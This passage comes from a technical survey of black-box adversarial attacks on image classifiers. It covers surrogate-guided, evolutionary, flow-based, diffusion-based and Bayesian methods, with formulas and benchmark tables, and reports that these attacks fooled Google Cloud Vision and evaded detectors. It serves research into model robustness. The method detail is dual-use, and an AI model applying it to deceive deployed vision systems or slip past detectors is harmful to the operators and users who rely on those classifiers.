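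The strongest optimizer was CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and learns its covariance to favor combinations of tiles that have worked. On Inception v3, the continuous version with CMA-ES failed on 0.8% of images and averaged 630 queries, about three times Square Attack's mean. On VGG-16, it averaged seven times as many queries as Square Attack. The discrete version, with a simplified covariance, had a median of 20 queries on Inception v3, slightly below Square Attack's 24, but failed on 2.3% of images. Meunier and colleagues also found that a single random pattern of tiles of the right size often fools a network, so they started their searches from such patterns, much as Square Attack starts from stripes.

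*EvoBA* (2021) applies a simple evolution strategy to attacks that change as few pixels as possible, and Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu report that it needs fewer queries than SimBA.

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three strategies, all with 32 × 32 × 3 perturbations enlarged to image size, ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The simplest, the (1+1) strategy, keeps one image, proposes a Gaussian change to all the values at once and accepts it if the loss improves. It adjusts its step size based on how often changes are accepted. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

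| Strategy | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) | 69.5%; 3,127 | 70.7%; 2,994 | 80.2%; 2,006 |
| NES | 86.9%; 1,766 | 89.8%; 1,496 | 94.9%; 829 |
| CMA-ES | 98.9%; 451 | 99.9%; 294 | 100%; 156 |

CMA-ES also did much better on targeted attacks against ResNet-50, with a 77.1% success rate against 6.2% for the (1+1) strategy and 4.2% for NES. The NES figures are hard to generalise from because Qiu and colleagues used a population of one, whereas Ilyas and colleagues averaged over dozens of samples per step.

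Counted the same way, Square Attack needed a mean of about 226 queries on Inception v3 and 73 on ResNet-50. These are half and a quarter of the CMA-ES means, though the test images differ. Square Attack accepts changes by the same rule as the (1+1) strategy, which failed on nearly a third of the ResNet-50 images. The (1+1) strategy starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and clipping to ±0.05 sets 96% of the values to one of the two limits. Its first image is therefore almost a random pattern of tiles, which is often enough to fool the classifier on easy images and explains its median of 3 queries on VGG-16. On harder images, it has to improve thousands of values while changing all of them at once, so a change that helps in one region comes with changes that hurt in others.

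## Surrogate gradients as a guide, since 2019

Square Attack proposes the same kind of change for every image. An attacker with a surrogate model can tailor the change to the image, because the surrogate's gradient can be computed exactly without querying the target and often points roughly the same way as the target's. A transfer attack uses only the surrogate and often fails. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, ran a strong transfer attack from a ResNet-152 surrogate under an ℓ2 limit of 16.4, which fooled Inception v3 on 49.0% of the images and ResNet-50 on 68.6%. Since 2019, several attacks have used queries to the target to correct the directions taken from the surrogate.

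### Tilting random probes towards the surrogate

In their 2019 paper, Cheng and colleagues introduced P-RGF, short for prior-guided random gradient-free estimation. It averages slopes along random directions, as the Gaussian estimate does, but tilts every direction towards the surrogate's gradient. Let v be that gradient scaled to length 1, g the target's true gradient, and α the cosine between them. Each probe direction is

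u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

where r is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. With λ = 0 the probes ignore the surrogate, and with λ = 1 every probe is v itself.

To find the best λ, take g to have length 1 and let ĝ be the average of (u · g)u over q probes. The error E‖g − bĝ‖² depends on the scale b, and its minimum over b is 1 − F, where

F = (g · E[ĝ])² / E‖ĝ‖²

F plays the part of a squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient. On average, a probe has a squared component of λ along v and κ = (1 − λ)/(d − 1) along each perpendicular direction. Define

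P = λα² + κ(1 − α²)

R = λ²α² + κ²(1 − α²)

Then g · E[ĝ] = P, and R is the squared length of E[ĝ]. A single term (u · g)u has an average squared length of P, so averaging q independent terms gives

F(λ) = P² / [(1 − 1/q)R + P/q]

At λ = 1 this equals α², and at λ = 0 it is q(1 − α²)/(d + q − 2), almost the figure for ordinary random probes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value in between:

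λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / [2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1]

This holds when α² lies between 1/(d + 2q − 2) and (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). λ* is 0 below that range and 1 above it. The weight on the surrogate rises with α, and it falls as q grows if the surrogate is better than a random direction.

On Inception v3, a surrogate with α = 0.01 has about five times the cosine of a typical random direction. With q = 50, the formula gives λ* = 0.013, so each probe has a component of √0.013 ≈ 0.115 along v. The surrogate part adds 0.115 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011 to every measured slope, and the random part adds or subtracts about 0.0019. The table gives the resulting cosines, calculated from F. The last column shows the 2021 estimator described under bandit attacks, which uses one extra query to measure the slope along v and keeps the random probes separate.

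| α (surrogate alone) | λ* | Random probes alone | P-RGF | Slope along v measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0137 | 0.0138 | 0.0145 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.0137 | 0.0146 | 0.0169 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.0137 | 0.0163 | 0.0203 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.0137 | 0.0200 | 0.0242 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0137 | 0.0500 | 0.0518 |

Biasing P-RGF's random probes toward the surrogate's gradient helps little by itself. Once the cosine similarity α between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient exceeds 0.019, the optimal weight λ* on the surrogate's gradient is 1, so P-RGF uses that gradient directly and skips the 50 probes. Much of its query saving probably comes from these steps.

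The attacker has to estimate α, the cosine between the surrogate gradient v and the true gradient g. One query at x + μv gives the slope along v, which must be divided by the length of g. For a random unit vector w, the average of (w · g)² is ‖g‖²/d, so ten random probes give an estimate of the length with a typical error of about 22%. Cheng and colleagues re-estimate the length only every ten steps, because it changes slowly. They found that α fell as the attack went on, and λ* fell with it.

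Their surrogate was ResNet-152. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries each and an ℓ2 limit of √(0.001d), which is 16.4 for Inception v3. That is more than three times the limit of 5 in Square Attack's tests, so the two sets of query counts can't be compared. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
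|---|---|---|---|
| Random probes | 97.7%; 1,309 | 99.8%; 749 | 99.6%; 673 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.05 | 97.8%; 1,021 | 99.7%; 624 | 99.3%; 511 |
| P-RGF, λ* | 98.1%; 745 | 99.6%; 331 | 99.6%; 265 |
| Bandit, both priors | 97.2%; 874 | 94.9%; 278 | 96.8%; 512 |
| Random probes, tiled | 99.1%; 910 | 100%; 372 | 99.7%; 429 |
| P-RGF with λ*, tiled | 99.1%; 649 | 99.8%; 250 | 99.6%; 232 |

Using the surrogate cut the mean number of queries by 43% on Inception v3 and by 61% on ResNet-50, a smaller network from the same family as the surrogate. With tiled probes, which already use the similarity of gradients at neighbouring pixels, the reductions were only 29% and 46%.

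Cheng and colleagues also attacked three defended classifiers, using a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient. With tiled probes, the surrogate raised the success rate from 70.4% to 81.1% against JPEG compression of the input, from 54.9% to 82.3% against random resizing and padding, and from 83.7% to 89.6% against a network that removes noise from the input.

### Exploring only along surrogate gradients

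*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) keeps the bandit attack's running estimate of the gradient and its two queries per step, but replaces the random exploration direction with the gradient of a surrogate. At each step, the attack picks one of several surrogates at random, switches off a random share of that surrogate's units, and computes its gradient at the current image.

Dropout, which switches off units and is normally used to regularise training, compensates for having few surrogates. The gradients of five surrogates span five dimensions, and most of the target's gradient may lie outside them. Yan and colleagues found that adding random vectors to the set didn't help much. Dropout instead turns each surrogate into many slightly different ones. The share of units dropped rises from 5% to 50% during the attack.

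They tested untargeted attacks with up to 10,000 queries, at ε = 0.05 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they trained surrogate ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on 75,000 images that were not in the targets' training set. For CIFAR-10, they trained AlexNet (an early convolutional network) and four VGG networks on 2,000 images. Each table cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

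| Target | Bandit, both priors | Subspace attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 4.2%; 887; 222 | 1.1%; 462; 96 |
| PNAS-Net (ImageNet) | 12.1%; 1,437; 552 | 4.2%; 680; 160 |
| SENet (ImageNet) | 6.4%; 1,055; 300 | 1.9%; 456; 66 |
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.2%; 713; 266 | 0.3%; 392; 60 |
| PyramidNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.2%; 1,160; 610 | 0.7%; 555; 184 |

The surrogates roughly halved the mean number of queries on every target. But Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, averaged 197 queries on Inception v3 at the same ε and budget, with fewer failures. The test images differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a good search without a surrogate beat the bandit attack with these weakly trained surrogates. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Yan and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.8% and a mean of 7,695 queries.

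### Updating the surrogate from queries

P-RGF and the subspace attack keep the surrogate fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues retrained it using the target's responses to queries. They started from SimBA, which tries a fixed-size step in each direction and keeps it if the loss improves. SimBA+ picks pixels with probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient and blurs each step over the neighbouring pixels. SimBA++ alternates SimBA+ with runs of a transfer attack on the surrogate, each of which uses one query. LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack) adds the surrogate retraining to SimBA++.

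Suppose a query moved the image by Δ and changed the target's probability for the true class from P to P′. To first order, the target's gradient g satisfies

g · Δ = log P′ − log P

The surrogate's gradient g_s predicts a change of g_s · Δ. LeBA adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce

(g_s · Δ − γ(log P′ − log P))²

where γ allows for gradients of different sizes in the two networks. Training on this loss means differentiating the surrogate's gradient, so it needs second derivatives. LeBA also trains the surrogate to match the target's probabilities, and it updates the weights after every 24 recorded queries.

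With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Cheng and colleagues' images, ℓ2 limit and budget, Yang and colleagues obtained these success rates and mean query counts:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, blurred steps | 97.8%; 875 | 99.6%; 874 | 100%; 423 |
| SimBA+ | 98.2%; 725 | 99.7%; 717 | 100%; 366 |
| SimBA++ | 99.2%; 296 | 99.9%; 187 | 99.9%; 166 |
| LeBA | 99.4%; 244 | 99.9%; 179 | 99.9%; 146 |
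| Square Attack | 99.4%; 352 | 99.8%; 401 | 100%; 142 |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from alternating with the transfer attack. Learning the surrogate's weights cuts queries by a further 18% on Inception v3, 12% on VGG-16 and 5% on ResNet-50. The learned weights also helped on 1,000 new images, where attacks on Inception v3 took a mean of 151 queries, compared with 183 with the original weights. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, did as well as LeBA on VGG-16.

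Yang and colleagues say that LeBA improved on SimBA++ with every surrogate they tried. When they attacked Inception v3 using VGG-16 as the surrogate, LeBA had a higher success rate (99.1%, up from 98.7%) but did not save queries, averaging 337.8 to SimBA++'s 336.6.

### Median counts below twenty

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, argued that earlier attacks relied too little on the surrogate. Their method, GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second"), also takes SimBA steps. It tries a step along the surrogate's gradient, then the opposite step, and keeps whichever first improves the target's loss. If it has several surrogates, it tries each in turn. It falls back to the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of a surrogate's class scores only when every surrogate has failed at the current image. On ImageNet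 these fallback directions span at most 1,000 dimensions, and moving perpendicular to all of them doesn't change the surrogate's scores to first order. After any successful step, GFCS returns to the plain gradient.

The table gives the median number of queries for untargeted attacks on 2,000 images per target model, with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, an ℓ2 limit of √(0.001d) and a maximum of 10,000 queries. Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 98.6% of the images.

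| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, original settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, retuned | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| SimBA++ | 30 | 5 | 59 |
| LeBA | 8 | – | 27 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

LeBA's code crashed on ResNet-50. Retuning alone cut P-RGF's median query count to about a third, so earlier comparisons between these attacks partly reflected their default settings. GFCS had the lowest medians but failed on 1.4% of the Inception v3 images, compared with 0.55% for LeBA. Medians also don't show how many queries the hardest images take, and Lord and colleagues deliberately report no means because a few images take very many queries.

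With surrogate gradients alone, the attack succeeded on 75.9% of images against ResNet-50, 58.6% against VGG-16 and 38.3% against Inception v3, so the fallback matters for the rest. Using four surrogates instead of one raised the surrogate-only success rate on Inception v3 to 80.2% and lowered the full method's median query count there from 18 to 9.

Lord and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could compute good directions in advance and do without a surrogate at attack time. They ran SimBA along the principal components of surrogate gradients collected over many images. These directions worked better than single pixels or the principal components of the images, but no better than SimBA's low-frequency waves. GFCS, which computes a new gradient at every image, was far more efficient than all of them.

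*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced BASES, which searches over the weights of 20 surrogate models instead of over the image. The weights start equal and always sum to 1. A white-box PGD attack on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses produces one perturbed image, which BASES submits to the target. If that image fails, BASES picks one weight and tries both raising and lowering it. It runs PGD for each change, queries the target with both images, keeps the weights that gave the lower loss, and moves on to another weight. The search has only 20 dimensions, and every image it tries already fools many of the surrogates.

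Cai and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images at ε = 16/255, about 0.063, with at most 50 queries for BASES and 500 for its rivals. These are success rates and mean queries for targeted attacks:

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFCS | 89.1%; 101 | 95.2%; 76 | 92.9%; 86 |
| BASES | 95.9%; 3.0 | 99.4%; 1.8 | 99.7%; 1.8 |

Untargeted attacks took a mean of 1.2 queries at success rates of 99.8% or more. Much of this success comes from the strength of the ensemble before any search. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, the first image, made with equal weights on the surrogates, already hit the target class 54% of the time, and 50 queries raised that to 96%. An ensemble of four surrogates did much worse than one of 20, but with 20, producing each query takes about 18 seconds of local computation on a graphics card.

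### Trying pixels in the surrogate's order

*GreedyPixel* makes less use of the surrogate than any of these attacks. It ranks the pixels by the surrogate's gradient and visits them in that order. At each pixel it queries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels, and keeps the best one if it lowers the target's margin loss. Ranking by an adversarially trained surrogate worked better than ranking by an ordinary network or using a random order.

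Wang and colleagues claim success rates close to those of white-box attacks, from tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with convolutional networks and transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The claim is plausible for small images, where one pass over all the pixels takes 8,192 queries. For a 224 × 224 image, one pass takes 401,408 queries, so a budget of 10,000 covers 1,250 pixels, or 2.5% of the image. Matching a white-box attack at that size requires either a surrogate that ranks the right pixels first or a far larger budget.

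The theory behind the claim is also limited. It shows only that the loss never rises and that repeated passes reach a point where no change to a single pixel lowers it, and that point can be far from the best. If the loss fell only when two particular pixels changed together, the search would reject each change on its own. The evidence for restricting perturbations to ±ε is 1,000 examples from AutoAttack, in which 70.43% of the perturbation values were at the limit. This is weak evidence, like the similar evidence for the parsimonious attack, because sign steps push values to the limit anyway.

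### How realistic the surrogate is

In most of these experiments, the attacker's surrogate was trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the target. One objection is that this makes the task easy, and that a real attacker facing a private model would have no such surrogate. Lord and colleagues call the realism of the setting "a controversial question, and one we are agnostic to". They are interested in the low query counts as evidence that different architectures learn very similar functions. They add that researchers who do study this setting should know how easy it is.

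Yan and colleagues tested the objection most directly by attacking the same CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with surrogates trained on different sets of images. The last row is the bandit attack, which uses no surrogate.

| Surrogates' training images | Mean queries | Median queries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own 50,000 | 111 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 others | 212 | 22 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 others | 392 | 60 | 0.3% |
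| No surrogate | 713 | 266 | 1.2% |

Sharing the target's data cut the attack's mean query count by a factor of 3.5, so the objection is right about the published counts. Surrogates trained on 2,000 other images still nearly halved the bandit attack's mean query count. Dropout was essential here, since without it the attack with the weakest surrogates failed on 9.6% of images. The 2,000 images came from a collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, so the test covers surrogates trained on little data but not on data from a different task.

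The target's architecture also affects how well surrogates guide an attack. BASES attacked VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 with an ensemble that included two other VGG networks, two other DenseNets and another ResNeXt. In a label-only setting, Cai and colleagues prepared a sequence of queries against VGG-19 and replayed it against six other networks. The attack fooled five of them almost every time. It fooled the sixth, a large vision transformer, on 18% of images at the first query and 63% by the end, although the ensemble contained one smaller transformer. This result probably understates what BASES could do against such a model, because the replayed attack did not use the target's scores to adjust the ensemble weights.

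The evidence on robust targets is limited. LeBA succeeded on 98.9% of images against an adversarially trained Inception v3, averaging 355 queries compared with 388 for Square Attack. Against another adversarially trained Inception v3, the subspace attack with ordinary surrogates failed on 2.6% of images and averaged 607 queries, while the bandit attack failed on 3.2% and averaged 931. But neither model was much harder to attack than an undefended one, even without a surrogate. In the same tests, Square Attack needed 352 queries on the undefended network, and the bandit attack needed 887. These results are therefore weak evidence about models that withstand such attacks far better.

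Cai and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that public image classifiers are plentiful, though they concede that a diverse ensemble may be hard to assemble for other tasks. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision without knowing its training data, architecture or full list of labels. At ε = 12/255, BASES changed the top label on 91 of 100 images with a mean of 2.9 queries. This is the best evidence that public surrogates work against a private system, but the criterion was lenient. Any new top label counted, even a near-synonym of the old one, whereas Guo and colleagues had required SimBA to remove all of an image's original top three labels.

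## Learned search spaces and Bayesian optimisation, since 2019

Some attacks since 2019 try to find a better space to search than pixels. BASES searches over the weights it gives to 20 surrogate models. Other attacks fit the space to one image during the attack or train a generator beforehand. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to the losses returned so far and uses it to choose the next query.

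### Fitting a distribution to each image

The NES attack moves a single image and uses a tiny Gaussian cloud around it only to estimate a gradient. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) look for a whole distribution inside the ε-ball from which almost any sample fools the classifier. Their method, N Attack, minimises the average margin loss of the samples:

J(w) = E[L(Π(g(w + μu)))]

Here w is the centre of the distribution, μ its width and u a Gaussian direction. The map g turns a list of numbers into an image, and Π clips that image to the ball. Each iteration has four steps:

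1. Draw 300 directions u and form z = w + μu for each.
2. Turn each z into an image with g(z) = (tanh z + 1)/2, then clip it. On ImageNet, z has 32 × 32 × 3 values, which the attack first enlarges by interpolation.
3. Query all 300 images, subtract the mean from their losses and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Move w against the average of the directions, each weighted by its standardised loss.

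The limit is 600 iterations, or 180,000 queries per image.

N Attack and NES both follow the gradient of a smoothed loss. Li and colleagues argue that N Attack copes with networks that aren't smooth because it never estimates the network's own gradient, but this suggests a larger difference in principle than there is. The methods differ more in the width of their sampling distributions, with a μ of 0.1 for N Attack and 0.001 for NES. N Attack's μ typically shifts a mid-grey value by about 0.05, so with ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, clipping pushes more than half of such values to the edge of their allowed range.

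Li and colleagues added the changes to the NES attack one at a time to see which mattered, and tested each version on two defended CIFAR-10 networks. One network recodes pixel values as strings of bits and was trained with adversarial training, and the other switches off units at random.

| Version | Bit encoding | Random switching |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| Clipping inside the loss | 54.7% | 97.7% |
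| Also the map g | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| Also standardised losses | 90.9% | 100% |
| N Attack | 91.2% | 100% |

Against 13 published defences, N Attack succeeded on every image for six and on more than 90% of images for five others. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and N Attack succeeded on 47.9% and 75.3% of images against them. Li and colleagues retuned the step size and the number of samples for images on which the standard run had failed, so these rates apply to an attacker who can try again.

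### Generators trained before the attack

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2020) introduced TREMBA. Like AutoZOOM, it searches the short code of a trained network, but its decoder is trained to turn the code into a perturbation that fools a surrogate model instead of rebuilding the image. To attack the target, it encodes the image once and then runs NES on the code. The surrogate limits how useful the decoder can be. Li and colleagues found that most adversarial examples made for one defended network failed against the others.

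*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) needs no surrogate. It uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into images, trained only on clean images. Because the flow is invertible, the attack can compute the exact noise vector that corresponds to the original image. It starts from that vector, uses NES to optimise the centre of a Gaussian in the noise space, and clips every generated image to the ε-ball.

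To first order, the change in the image is the small change in the noise multiplied by the flow's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives. This makes the pixel changes depend on one another, so the perturbation follows the image's structure. Dolatabadi and colleagues contrast this with N Attack, whose perturbations they describe as having independent components. That is true of N Attack on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its interpolation also links neighbouring pixels.

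They tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with at most 10,000 queries and 20 samples per step. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean number of queries on images where all four attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, both priors | 98.8%; 553 | 37.1%; 1,063 |
| SimBA | 99.99%; 238 | 35.5%; 463 |
| N Attack | 100%; 238 | 39.0%; 875 |
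| AdvFlow | 99.4%; 949 | 41.2%; 422 |

AdvFlow was the slowest attack on the ordinary network but the most successful on the robust one. It also succeeded more often than N Attack, with fewer queries, on the other five robust networks in the test, which covered CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. On the robust house-number networks, however, SimBA needed fewer queries than AdvFlow. N Attack and AdvFlow checked for success only every 200 queries, which inflates their query counts on easy images.

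The clearer benefit is that AdvFlow's images are harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, one detector scored 98% at telling N Attack's images from clean ones, where 50% is chance, but 67% against AdvFlow's. It scored 99.5% when the flow was untrained, so training on clean images accounts for the difference. On the house-number images the gap was narrower (73% against 65%), and another detector did slightly better against AdvFlow than against N Attack.

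Two later attacks combine a trained model with a surrogate. CGAttack, which Feng, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, trains a flow on surrogates to give a distribution of perturbations for any image. It then keeps most of the flow's parameters and uses queries to adjust the rest, to reduce the effect of surrogate bias. *DifAttack*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), trains an autoencoder to separate the features that make an image adversarial from those that determine its appearance, then uses queries to change only the adversarial features.

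| Attack | Trained beforehand | Surrogate needed | What the queries search |
|---|---|---|---|
| N Attack | nothing, or a network that suggests a start | no | centre of a Gaussian for each image |
| TREMBA | encoder and decoder for perturbations | yes | the decoder's input code |
| AdvFlow | flow on clean images | no | centre of a Gaussian in the flow's noise space |
| CGAttack | flow on adversarial perturbations | yes | the Gaussian that feeds the flow |
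| DifAttack | autoencoder on clean and adversarial images | yes | the adversarial features |

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. The 2026 diffusion attack by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ZOO) runs a score-based search between those steps. It adds noise to the original picture by running the last 5 of 20 denoising steps in reverse, then denoises it again. Before the first of these five denoising steps and after each one, the attack spends up to Q queries changing the latent, the compressed version of the image that the model works on. It therefore uses at most 6Q queries per image. Each change stays within 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm, and later denoising steps smooth it into natural-looking content.

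Chen and colleagues put six score-based attacks into this loop and measured the accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers, which averaged 89.4% on clean images. The table gives the average accuracy after each attack.

| Attack on the latent | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD (one-sided random differences) | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
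| Bandit | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Square Attack easily beats NES and SignHunter in pixel space but loses to both in latent space. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dense updates of NES and SignHunter, which change every latent value in each query. Square Attack's squares also suit the way neighbouring pixels behave, but there is less reason to expect latent values to behave that way, because they pass through a decoder before reaching the classifier.

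The strongest transfer attack in the comparison left 17.7% accuracy and produced less natural images. It sent no queries to the target, so the comparison shows the benefit of using up to 720 queries but doesn't rank the method among score-based attacks. The method's results also can't be compared directly with those at ε = 0.05, because the final image has no pixel-space limit.

The diffusion model also accepts a class name as a prompt, so at each step the attack can use one extra query to find the classifier's runner-up class and steer the denoising towards it. With strong steering and 120 queries per step, this lowered the classifier's accuracy under ZOsignSGD from 12.1% to 6.1%, but the images looked less natural because features of the other class began to appear. Searching for a small change to the original prompt avoids most of that damage but takes up to 61 queries per step. For NES,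 ZOsignSGD and the bandit attack, those queries were more effective when used on the latent.

### Bayesian optimisation step by step

The attacks above mostly use each batch of queries once and then discard it. Bayesian optimisation keeps every result and uses them all to predict the loss of perturbations it hasn't tried. The usual predictor is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown losses as jointly Gaussian and assumes that similar perturbations have similar losses. A kernel k(δ, δ′) sets how strongly the losses of δ and δ′ are correlated. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) uses the Matérn kernel, for which the correlation falls from 1 for identical perturbations to 0.52 at a scaled distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

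Let y be the list of losses measured so far, K the matrix of kernel values between the tested perturbations, and k the list of kernel values between a new perturbation δ and the tested ones. If the prior mean is zero and the scores carry noise with variance r, the predicted loss at δ is Gaussian with mean m and variance s²:

m = kᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹y

s² = k(δ, δ) − kᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹k

For example, suppose the attacker has tested one perturbation and measured a loss of 1.4, and a new perturbation has a correlation of 0.5 with the first. With no noise and a prior variance of 1, the predicted loss is 0.7 and the variance is 0.75.

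An acquisition rule then chooses the next query. The common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the lowest loss so far, L⁺, with anything worse counting as zero:

EI = (L⁺ − m)·Φ(t) + s·φ(t), where t = (L⁺ − m)/s

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. If L⁺ = 1.0, candidate A, with a predicted loss of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has an expected improvement of 0.11. Candidate B, with a predicted loss of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, has an expected improvement of 0.20. The rule picks B despite its higher predicted loss, because its actual loss could turn out to be far lower.

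Shukla and colleagues' method, Bayes-Attack, works as follows:

1. Draw five random perturbations in a small space, such as 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 values. Enlarge each by repeating its values over square blocks, clip it to the ε-ball and query it.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the results.
3. Search for the perturbation with the highest expected improvement. This takes computation but no queries.
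4. Query that perturbation. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to step 2.

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) also shrinks the search space. It generates noise patterns from a formula with a few parameters and runs Bayesian optimisation on those parameters.

### Budgets of a few hundred queries

Shukla and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers at ε = 0.05 with at most 200 queries per image. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries.

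| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.2%; 152; 200 | 20.3%; 152; 200 | 16.4%; 152; 200 |
| Bandit, both priors | 56.6%; 44; 20 | 66.4%; 40; 16 | 62.1%; 45; 20 |
| Parsimonious | 72.3%; 79; 73 | 70.8%; 80; 73 | 60.2%; 84; 74 |
| Bayes-Attack | 74.2%; 17; 6 | 81.6%; 13; 6 | 63.0%; 22; 6 |

Bayes-Attack has the highest success rate on all three networks, though its lead is narrow on two. Much of its claimed 80% reduction in queries compared with the parsimonious attack arises because that attack measures 64 blocks before it changes the image. NES uses 100 queries per step, so it can take only two steps within the query limit.

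The median of 6 is also less impressive than it looks, because 6 is the lowest count the published algorithm can return. It tries five random perturbations first and checks for success only from the sixth query on. At least half of the successes therefore came at the first query the Gaussian process chose, when it had only five measurements. Almost any blocky pattern would probably have fooled the classifier on many of these images, as Meunier and colleagues found with random tiles.

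The test did not include Square Attack. On VGG-16, Square Attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 31 queries. At most 31/200, or 15.5%, of its images could have needed 200 queries or more, so its success rate at that budget was at least 84%, compared with 63% for Bayes-Attack. The gap is large, though the two attacks were tested on different images.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, tried Bayesian optimisation on targeted attacks that also minimise the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Their method keeps two copies of the perturbation. It uses queries to lower the loss of one copy and a formula to shrink the other, while a penalty pulls the two together. On MNIST, Bayesian optimisation took a mean of 52 queries to first succeed, compared with 494 for random gradient estimates. But it succeeded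 on only 87% of attacks, compared with 98.3%, and its perturbations were almost four times as long on MNIST and nearly 13 times as long on CIFAR-10. Bayesian optimisation found large perturbations that worked but could not refine them in about 50 queries. For ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues reported only the version with random gradient estimates.

### Why it stops scaling

Above 1,000 queries, the bandit and parsimonious attacks both overtook Bayes-Attack. One reason is that typical distances between random perturbations grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. Two perturbations a scaled distance of 1 apart in 48 dimensions would be about 4.5 apart in 972. The modelled correlation between their losses would drop from 0.52 to 0.002, so testing one would give almost no information about the other. Longer length scales in the kernel restore the correlation, but then the model can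 represent only very smooth losses. The kernel also has one length scale per dimension, so the model must fit 972 of them to at most 200 measurements.

Solving the equations for m takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so a fit with 10,000 queries takes about 125,000 times as long as one with 200. The number of dimensions also matters. On MNIST, Shukla and colleagues found that searching a smaller space worked better than searching all 784 pixels, but nine dimensions were too few.

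Researchers are still developing general-purpose Bayesian optimisation methods for high-dimensional problems. *GRAPE* (2026), one such method, uses attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as benchmarks. The larger benchmark has 1,024 dimensions, less than half a percent as many as an Inception v3 input.

### A prior mean from a surrogate

A Gaussian process with a constant prior mean knows nothing about the classifier before the first query. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, use the loss of a surrogate model, L_s, as the prior mean instead. The prediction becomes

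m = L_s(δ) + kᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹(y − y_s)

where y_s lists the surrogate's losses at the tested perturbations. The Gaussian process now has to learn only the difference between the two networks. In the example above, suppose the surrogate's loss is 2.0 at the tested perturbation and 0.5 at the new one. The target's loss of 1.4 was 0.6 lower than the surrogate's, so the prediction for the new perturbation is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

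If the two networks behave alike, the difference is small and smooth, and a few queries are enough to model it well. Otherwise, the difference can be harder to learn than the loss itself, and the prior makes the attack worse. Cheng and colleagues therefore multiply L_s by a coefficient that they adjust during the attack, much as P-RGF adjusts its weight on the surrogate's gradient.

### A small network in place of the Gaussian process

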